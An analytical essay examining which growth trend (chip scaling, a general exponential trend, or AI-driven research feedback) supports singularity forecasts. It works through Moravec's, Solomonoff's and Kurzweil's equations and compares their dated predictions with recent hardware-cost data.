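# Which growth trend underlies singularity forecasts: chip scaling, general exponential growth or research productivity

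## What singularity forecasts claim, and the shapes growth can take

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine capability rises so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) cites an early use of the word from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg collected nine meanings that the term has taken on since. Progress becomes infinite in only one of them, which he notes few people, if any, find plausible.

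Singularity forecasts rely on different trends. Some forecasters extrapolate the improvement of computer chips. Others treat chips as one instance of an exponential trend across technology as a whole. Still others expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. These forecasts would fare differently if chips stopped improving. A forecast based on chip scaling would lose its main support. Someone who believes in a general exponential trend would expect another technology to continue it. A forecast based on research feedback would depend on whether AI could keep improving its software on existing chips.

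The chip trend, known as Moore's law, is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) writes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which works out to 25 doublings in fifty years. Many writers use the name more loosely, for the speed of computers or the amount of computing a dollar buys, but one of these quantities can stall while another keeps rising.

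### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but that change speeds up because each advance in technology helps produce the next. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when artificial intelligence will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, with his "law of accelerating returns". Moore's law is only one of these curves. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong also lists internet speed, gene sequencing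 and the resolution of brain scans, and gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2045.

The event-horizon school argues that because human brains produced all progress so far, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known once technology improves on human intelligence. Its strong claim is that nobody can foresee that future at all, just as nobody can say where a chess computer will move without playing at its level. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the word "singularity", held this view. It doesn't include a growth curve, so Vinge based his date on hardware trends. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described hardware progress as "an amazingly steady curve" and therefore expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He still reasoned this way in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), which set out one scenario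 in which hardware trends level out and another in which their continued exponential growth leads to a singularity.

The intelligence-explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Because intelligence produces technology, a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the claim, which Yudkowsky held, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produce superintelligence before reaching physical limits. Yudkowsky added that this progress need not follow a smooth exponential.

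He held that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will look like in 2099. Human engineers achieved the two-year doubling while thinking at human speed. If faster and better minds take over the engineering, there is no reason to expect the same doubling time, so extending the trend to 2099 assumes that no intelligence explosion happens. Someone in the intelligence-explosion school can still use Moore's law, but only to estimate when machines become good enough to start the loop. A slowdown in chip progress before that point would delay or prevent the explosion. A later slowdown would matter only to the extent that the loop depended on better chips.

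Advocates did not always keep these roles separate. In *Singularity Objections*, a list of stock objections and replies posted to an online mailing list in January 2008, Thomas McCabe answers the charge that Kurzweil's graphs are unrealistic by saying that the case for AI being near "does not depend on Ray Kurzweil's predictions" (McCabe, 2008). He refers the reader to another entry for the reasons, which are mostly about processing power. He argues there that more processing power, combined with better brain scanning, would probably yield AI, that by some estimates the top supercomputers already had enough to match a human brain, and that with enough of it, programmers might evolve a mind without understanding how it works. McCabe answers the objection that Moore's law is slowing down by saying that the transistor count had stayed on trend into 2007 and 2008 and that engineers expected at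 least another decade of growth. When he considers whether a war or other crisis might interrupt progress, he cites a few centuries of exponential technological growth, which continued even through the Second World War.

These replies do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can reject Kurzweil's dated curves and still think that AI needs a great deal of cheap computing. But the list leaves it unclear what would count against the forecast. If chips only have to reach the scale of a brain once, and by the estimates McCabe cites they already have, then a slowdown in Moore's law hardly matters any more. That would be the natural answer to the objection that Moore's law is slowing down, but McCabe instead answered that it was not.

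More recent definitions are stricter about what has to grow, but they still differ on how it grows. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to critics like Thorstad. They define the hypothesis as a period of rapid, though not necessarily accelerating, progress that follows once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They separate a weak version from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

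### The family dA/dt = kA^p

Most of the growth patterns in this debate belong to one family of equations, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as the standard starting point:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the amount of capability gained per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p fixes how strongly present capability feeds into further growth: when A doubles, the rate of gain rises by a factor of 2^p. (Authors differ on the letter; Ord writes r and Sandberg φ.)

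When p = 0, A increases by the same amount every year, so growth is linear. When p = 1, A increases by the same percentage every year, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is eventually faster than linear but slower than any exponential. For instance, p = ½ makes A grow with the square of time. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date.

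This is because each doubling in this family takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. For linear growth (p = 0) that factor is 2, so going from 1 to 2 takes one step, from 2 to 4 two steps, and from 4 to 8 four. For exponential growth (p = 1) it is 1. For p = 2 it is one half, so if the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Any p above 1 shrinks the intervals by a fixed proportion and also gives a finite end date, though that date is far off if p is only slightly above 1. Ord calls this singular growth. The usual example is the hyperbola, which every p above 1 produces.

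Growth with a rising percentage rate is called super-exponential, and within this family every super-exponential curve is also singular. Ord shows that this is a result of the formula and isn't true of super-exponential growth in general. Suppose a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth stays super-exponential, but A is finite at every date because it rises only as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Rising growth rates alone therefore don't show that a mathematical singularity lies ahead. The distinction matters in practice because a research loop with a minimum time per round can complete only finitely many rounds by any given date.

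### What "accelerating" means

"Accelerating" growth can mean growth that speeds up in absolute terms or in percentage terms. In Thorstad's example, a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4 in percentage terms, but equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms and is constant in percentage terms, while linear growth is constant in absolute terms and slows in percentage terms. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about an exponential curve and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating. The answer also depends on how progress is measured, since the same history can be linear on one scale and exponential on another.

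How much the shape matters comes out when each kind of growth has to cover the same distance, a thousandfold rise from a starting level of 1:

| Growth | p | Example | Time from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | one unit a year | 999 years |
| Exponential | 1 | 2% a year | about 350 years |
| Exponential | 1 | a doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Singular | 2 | first doubling takes two years | just under 4 years |

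The two exponential rows differ by more than three hundred years, so knowing that growth is exponential is of little use without knowing the rate. Exponential growth can also start out slower than linear growth. A quantity growing by one unit a year stays ahead of one growing by 2% a year for about 285 years. The linear figure depends entirely on the size of the step. At one unit a day, the same thousandfold rise takes less than three years. Sandberg's models include a "linear singularity", in which machines overtake people without any acceleration.

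Thorstad uses the exponential figures to argue that even a doubling every two years is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion, and that most authors therefore mean something faster. He cites a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. The most useful definition of a fast takeoff for comparing forecasts is a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. Bostrom, however, reserves "fast" for takeoffs that last minutes, hours or days, and calls a takeoff over months or years "moderate".

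### When the equation reaches infinity

One objection to singular equations is that nothing real becomes infinite. A well-known example from outside AI is a population forecast from 1960. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation with an exponent very close to 2 to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and calculated that the population would become infinite around late 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the margin of error was five and a half years either way, and that the three picked the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. When the day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The equation had no term for people choosing to have fewer children. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs interviewed, its projections were fairly accurate through the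 1980s and began to falter around 1993.

Defenders and critics of singularity forecasts can both cite this episode. Ord doubts that anyone who works with singular models expects the infinity to arrive. The claim is only that such a curve may fit better than an exponential for a while, but capability could still rise enormously in that time if the curve is steep enough. Thorstad answers that the forecast needs growth to continue across many orders of magnitude, which no fit to past data can establish. The population record supports his caution. The formula began to fail before the world's population had doubled from its 1960 level of about 3 billion, and a thousandfold rise takes ten doublings.

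For AI, then, much depends on what determines p. One factor is research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort, which can fall steeply as a field uses up its easier discoveries. Thorstad cites drug development in the United States, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Falling productivity lowers p, but more capable AI could raise it by supplying more research effort.

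In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) models that second influence alone. He assumes that each new unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, which Moravec calls "a regular Moore's law". If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their own speed, each gain in speed brings the next one sooner. The growth rate of speed becomes proportional to speed itself, and p rises from 1 to 2. In both cases speed rises because components get smaller, so it would stop rising if miniaturization stopped. An AI that improved its own software would not depend on smaller transistors in this way, though it might still need many chips to run its experiments.

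## The case for chip scaling

The case for chip scaling is that computing power limits AI progress, because programs have tended to become capable once computers were fast enough for them. The price of computing has also fallen steadily enough to extrapolate. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much computing a human brain does and predict when a machine that powerful will be cheap. If such machines then take over the work of improving chips, the trend speeds up, so the forecast of human-level AI also implies a singularity.

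In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) took his evidence for the first claim mostly from machine perception. A computer running at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) could track a white line, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. More computing power also reduced the need for human ingenuity. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for letter shapes. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs learned everything that way.

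This went against the prevailing opinion in AI. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The computers available to AI researchers then stayed at about 1 MIPS for some 35 years. They began to get faster around 1990, and by the mid-1990s robots were driving long distances, which they could not do before. That timing fits Moravec's view better than McCarthy's. But perception involves a lot of raw data, so speed may matter more there than in reasoning or research.

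### From brain size to a date

Moravec extended the pattern to a whole mind by estimating how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue. He based the estimate on the retina, which biologists understand well. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points of an image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

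Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody had measured that fraction.

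The forecast date depends on who pays for the hardware. Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to pass 10^14 within a decade, but he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful. In an exchange of comments, Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers determined the pace of AI research. He pointed out that if it was the median researcher's, the field could speed up greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec's paper used a threshold of $1,000 per brain. By his data, computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s, and at that rate the hardware for humanlike robots would arrive in the 2020s.

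The method can tolerate large errors in estimates of the brain's computing power. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years. Moravec, for example, raised his estimate from 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s, when he switched to the retina method. He raised it again to 10^14 in the 1990s, when he scaled up by volume instead of by neuron count. Yet his date for a cheap machine of that power stayed between 2020 and 2030, because computing costs had fallen faster than he expected. He was less successful when his forecast relied on a budget. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo program could assemble a trillion operations per second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but no such project took place.

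Kurzweil used the same method with higher numbers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that reproducing what each brain region does would take 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10^19. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power for the lower estimate around 2023.

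Kurzweil's date for the singularity needs a further step, which the research group AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He projects that by the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains together. Kurzweil places the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when he expects a year's production to be a billion times larger. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the later level of production would transform society when the earlier one would not. The 2045 date therefore depends more on a judgment about how much computing would be enough than on the price trend.

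### How the dates turned out

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second. This figure has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The table's last column applies that rate to four estimates of the brain's computing power, counting one 8-bit operation as one of the forecaster's operations. Joseph Carlsmith made the 10^15 estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match human performance.

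| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Original date for $1,000 | Date at the 2023–25 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2020s | about 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | 10^15 | none | about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, by region | 10^16 | about 2023 | about 2036 |
| Kurzweil, in neural detail | 10^19 | none | about 2053 |

Moravec's hardware date was about right. The calculation favors his forecast in some ways, since it uses the chips' theoretical peak speed and leaves out the rest of the computer. Counting 16-bit operations instead would move every date in the last column back by 1.7 years, but his would still fall in the 2020s.

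Kurzweil's date for 10^16 was too early. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a review of his forecasts, finds that even on his own data, computing per dollar in 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of his prediction. The figure he gave Science Friday, 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, is about a seventy-fourth of what he had forecast. Much of the gap comes from the growth rate. In 2005 he said that computer power was doubling every year and that the doubling time was still shrinking. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Over about eighteen years, that is a doubling every sixteen months, whereas doubling every year would have given a factor of 260,000.

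So the method is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors about the brain. A millionfold gap takes about 20 years to close if computing per dollar doubles every year, and 34 years if it doubles every 1.7 years.

Kurzweil's date would hold if the brain's computing power were estimated lower. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of his 2024 book, reports that he now puts the brain at 10^14, and on Science Friday he spoke of about a trillion. *Halfway to the Singularity*, however, credits him with 10^16 throughout. Hardware reached 10^14 on time, but a forecast is hard to test if its threshold can be changed afterward. He has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

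Moravec's assumption about money has held up less well than his assumption about chips. According to Epoch, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At peak speed, those chips could do about 10^22 8-bit operations per second, enough for a hundred million brains by Moravec's estimate, a million by Kurzweil's lower estimate and a thousand by his higher one. Anyone with a large budget can therefore already buy enough hardware to match a brain's computing power, and further price drops mainly determine how many such machines the same money buys.

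Chip trends do not show when the necessary software will be ready. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected brain scanning to supply the rest, since scanner resolution was doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress against the hardware schedule, so nothing shows that the software and hardware would arrive together. Moravec's examples of learning programs are a better answer to the software problem, because in them faster computers let the software learn from data what programmers had once put in by hand.

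### When machines improve the chips

These dates assume that people keep improving chips at their usual pace. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if machines helped. Ord presents the idea as a simple series in which AI supplies all the labor behind Moore's law and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The artificial researchers run on the faster computers, so the doublings follow the p = 2 pattern of two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series takes four years. The tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold gain, would take about a day and a half.

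The model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is slower and includes a budget. Computing costs halve every four years while people do the research. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the community is twice as large and the halving time falls to two years. Solomonoff writes c for the size of the community, with the human one as 1, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

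dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, each dollar adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second makes the percentage growth of x proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733 so that the human community alone doubles x in four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. If R is zero, c stays at 1 and an ordinary Moore's law continues. If R is positive, the c² term makes the size of the community become infinite at a finite date.

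The date depends heavily on the budget, R. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and infinity comes after 4.62 years. It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 forty years later. Ten thousand artificial computer scientists would then cost $100 million in about 2025, and if $10 million a year were spent on them, his equation would reach infinity about eleven years later. His price was a reasonable guess, since at the end of 2025 chips matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power (10^14 operations per second) cost about $600, and chips matching Kurzweil's (10^16) cost about $57,000. But his budget was far too low. If AI chips kept selling at the pace of late 2025 and all of them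 ran chip researchers as good as human ones, his equation would reach infinity in about three months, even at the higher price per brain. Progress would then depend on whether AI can do the research and whether factories can keep up, rather than on money or hardware.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He also recognized that his forecast depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past." He thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, not chips, and that developing one could take anywhere from one to fifty years.

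### Moravec's equations

Moravec's 1999 equations track knowledge rather than money. W is the world's knowledge and V is computer speed, in units chosen to make the constants disappear. He assumes that each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, so V = exp(W). He reasons that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better sorting algorithm halves the work, a new processor design gets twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new kind of circuit fits twice as many gates into the same space, the combined gain is eightfold.

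If humans do research at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, then knowledge grows linearly, W = t, and speed grows exponentially, V = exp(t), which is the ordinary Moore's law. If speed doubles every two years, one unit of time in the model is about 2.9 years.

If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V. Since V = exp(W), this becomes exp(−W) dW = dt. Choosing the zero of time so that the constant of integration is zero gives exp(−W) = −t, so V = −1/t, where t starts negative and rises to zero. Speed is ¼ at t = −4, ½ at t = −2, 1 at t = −1 and 2 at t = −½. These doublings take two units of time, then one, then half, as in Solomonoff's series, and speed becomes infinite at t = 0.

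Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at a steady pace while machines gradually overtake them. This gives dW/dt = 1 + V, whose solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Long before t = 0, V is approximately exp(t), the ordinary Moore's law, and close to t = 0 it is approximately −1/t. The machines' share of the research is V/(1 + V), which equals exp(t). If computer speed used to double every two years, this share also doubles every two years until it reaches 100%.

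| Years before infinity | Machines' share of research | Pace of research (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 6 | 13% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 29 |

Six years before the singularity, research is only 14% faster than it would be without machines, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. When machines contribute as much as people, only one ordinary doubling time remains. If the model were right, a long record of steady exponential growth would be no reason to expect steady growth to continue.

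Moravec called his assumption that computing speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W, or V = exp(W), "surely too optimistic". New knowledge can make older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge also takes computing power. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. The model still produces a singularity if speed grows only as exp(√W), or even as the exponential of the fourth root of W. If speed grows in proportion to knowledge, V = W, the result is only exponential growth. But V = W² does produce a singularity, and this would hold if both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing, dW/dt is then 1 + W², so W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Ord recounts that Moravec later found the borderline to be only slightly above V = W.

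Kurzweil used the same two variables in his 2005 appendix but reached a different result. He assumed that computing speed, V, is proportional to knowledge, W, and that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially. Knowledge then grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite at every date. He acknowledged that a rule such as dW/dt = W² would produce a singularity, but found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. The two men's equations differ in how strongly knowledge raises computing speed, which neither man measured directly. The mathematics shows which assumptions produce a singularity but gives little reason to choose among them.

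In Moravec's model, steady research produces Moore's law, and the singularity comes from researchers getting faster. The real Moore's law has needed a growing number of researchers. The knowledge in the model's equations doesn't have to be about chips. Moravec introduces V as the result of miniaturization, but his first example of an innovation is the sorting algorithm, which speeds up a computer without changing its hardware. In this model, the case for chips therefore becomes a case about research, and chips are one of the things that research can improve.

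### Heat, atoms and factories

Thorstad argues that physical and financial limits are ending Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same area pushes more energy through it, and beyond some point the circuit overheats. The best circuits have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that scale quantum effects interfere with their operation. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. According to Thorstad, many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has.

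Engineers have issued such warnings before, and in 1998 Moravec answered two rounds of them. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometers, experts warned about heat, stray radiation and the wavelength of the light that prints the circuits. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and improved insulation, and progress sped up. Many of the solutions had existed in laboratories before the industry needed them. The second round came in 1996, as details approached 0.1 micrometers and the price of a factory approached a billion dollars. Moravec replied that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller numbers and at a higher cost per chip, so he took the huge factories as a sign of fierce competition. He also expected new devices to take over, such as quantum dots, which work better as they get smaller.

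He was right that the industry would get past 0.1 micrometers and a billion dollars, but it did so with transistors, which quantum dots did not replace. The limit that Thorstad describes is also harder to get around than the earlier ones, because it comes from the size of atoms. Even a transistor one atom wide would allow only a hundredfold increase in density on a flat chip, which is fewer than seven doublings, while a thousandfold increase takes ten. Stacking transistors in layers would make more room but would make heat harder to remove.

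Manufacturing is a particular problem for the feedback loop. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Better chips require mines, power plants, factories and specialized equipment, and faster thinking doesn't speed all of these up equally. In Solomonoff's series, the tenth doubling would leave a day and a half to design and manufacture new chips. The limits therefore weaken the case for a chip-driven singularity much more than they weaken the predicted dates for brain-scale hardware. Computing on that scale arrived before transistors reached the limit of shrinking, but a loop that depends on ever-better chips needs many more doublings, each taking less time than the last.

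The price of computing was still falling quickly in 2025. By Epoch's estimate, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. The improvement is uneven. Performance per dollar hardly rose from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled when a new generation of Nvidia chips came to dominate the market. Smaller transistors are only part of the reason for the gains. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits growing transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements, but also chip designs specialized for AI. Simpler number formats also helped. Computing can therefore keep getting cheaper for a while after Moore's law in the strict sense has ended, although gains from specialization may run out too.

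The doubling times fit the chip-based forecast less well. Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Companies had automated more and more of the design work, and the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers had fallen from two years to less than nine months. Computers already seemed to be speeding up their own improvement, and Moravec thought doubling times might shorten further. Instead, Epoch's figure for 2023 to 2025 is about 20 months. The comparison is imperfect because Moravec tracked general-purpose computers and Epoch tracks AI chips. But in Moravec's mixed model the doubling time can only get shorter. If it has lengthened while computers took on more of the design work, their help has not been enough to offset the growing difficulty of making better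 chips.

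## The case for a general exponential trend

A general exponential trend could outlast the shrinking of transistors, because another technology could take over when one stalls. A forecaster can extend such a trend without knowing which technology will come next.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that progress with any one method follows an S-curve: slow at first, then very fast, then leveling off as the method approaches its limit. He calls such a method a paradigm, and his main example is the shrinking of transistors on a chip. When one paradigm levels off, engineers shift to another that is just entering its steep phase. Together, the successive S-curves form a continuing exponential.

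Kurzweil argues that each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. He adds that success attracts money, so the resources going into a technology also grow. The first effect alone would give exponential growth, and he argues that adding the second makes the growth rate itself rise.

Kurzweil's main evidence is how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum-tube machines, machines with separate transistors, and machines with integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curve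 upward. He estimates that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

He fitted a formula to the data. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y, then

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

For $1,000, this gives about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The implied doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and less than 11 months in 2025.

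Computing could be a special case, so Kurzweil also cites technologies that depend less on transistors. Magnetic storage improved exponentially too. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed then possible, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

Kurzweil generalizes from such cases to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This figure is correct if the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times and so on, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. With smooth doubling, it would be about 14,800. The premise is much weaker than the arithmetic, because "overall progress", unlike computing, has no unit or price, and Kurzweil doesn't explain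 how he measured its doubling.

In his account, the singularity is the nearly vertical part of this curve, where growth is still finite but too fast for unaided people to follow.

### What later data show about computing

Two independent studies of long-run computing data partly support him. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (Nagy et al., 2011) tested six historical series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The tests rejected a constant exponential rate for all six series, but did not reject super-exponential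 growth, in which doubling times fall.

So the growth of computing did speed up over the long run, as Kurzweil said, but the studies don't establish whether it sped up continuously. Slow exponential growth before the 1940s and faster exponential growth afterward would also look like an upward curve on his chart, but one such change in the growth rate would give no reason to expect another.

The exponential trend has continued since 2001, but its growth rate has not kept rising. Recent doubling times of 16 to 20 months are much longer than the 11 months or less that his formula implies for 2025.

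This is a problem for Kurzweil's explanation as well as his formula. In the model he attached to the essay, the percentage growth of computing per dollar is proportional to spending on computing, so doubling the spending should halve the doubling time. Buyers now spend about $60 billion a quarter on AI chips alone, yet the doubling time is longer than it was in 2001. More spending may still have helped by offsetting the growing difficulty of making better chips, but his model leaves that difficulty out.

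His prediction about paradigms is harder to judge. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would follow, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. The gains since then have come largely from silicon chips specialized for AI. Calling specialization the sixth paradigm would defend his prediction, but it would risk counting anything that keeps costs falling as a new paradigm. The claim that a new paradigm always arrives would then mean only that costs have kept falling.

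### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil traces the trend back to long before computers. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major body plans of animals tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and he thought that by 2001 a paradigm shift took only a few years.

Such a list depends on who chooses the milestones. People remember recent changes in detail and know little about distant ones. Someone writing in 2001 would naturally list the World Wide Web separately but might combine several thousand years of improvements in stone tools into one entry. The milestones would then cluster near the present even if the pace of change had been constant. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered the charge that he picked events to suit himself by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which showed a similar acceleration.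 His own choices therefore probably didn't produce the pattern, but the bias remains because the people who compiled the lists were all looking back from modern times. The price of computing is better evidence, since nobody has to judge which improvements were important.

The physicist Theodore Modis accepts that growth has been fast but disputes that it will continue. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student project at Stanford, reports his argument that much growth that looks exponential, such as that of oil production and world population, is the early part of an S-curve. Thorstad also uses the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population failed for this reason.

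Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he disagrees with Modis about whether the whole series will soon be limited by a ceiling. He argues that technology creates much of what it needs to grow, because each generation of tools makes the next one easier to build. Animals that spread into a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, instead multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but by his models that limit is more than a century away.

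The reply works better against the example of oil than against that of population. An oil field holds a fixed amount of oil, whereas computing has already moved from one physical basis to another several times. But population growth slowed while food was becoming more plentiful, because people chose to have fewer children. A trend can therefore end long before it reaches a physical limit if the behavior that drives it changes. In computing, for example, investors might decide that the next generation of chips isn't worth the cost.

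A clean exponential record is equally compatible with a ceiling only a few doublings away and with no ceiling at all. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − x/L), where x is the present level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 10%, which noisy data can easily hide, yet barely more than three doublings remain. Modis's examples justify some doubt about any long extrapolation, but they don't show when a particular trend will slow.

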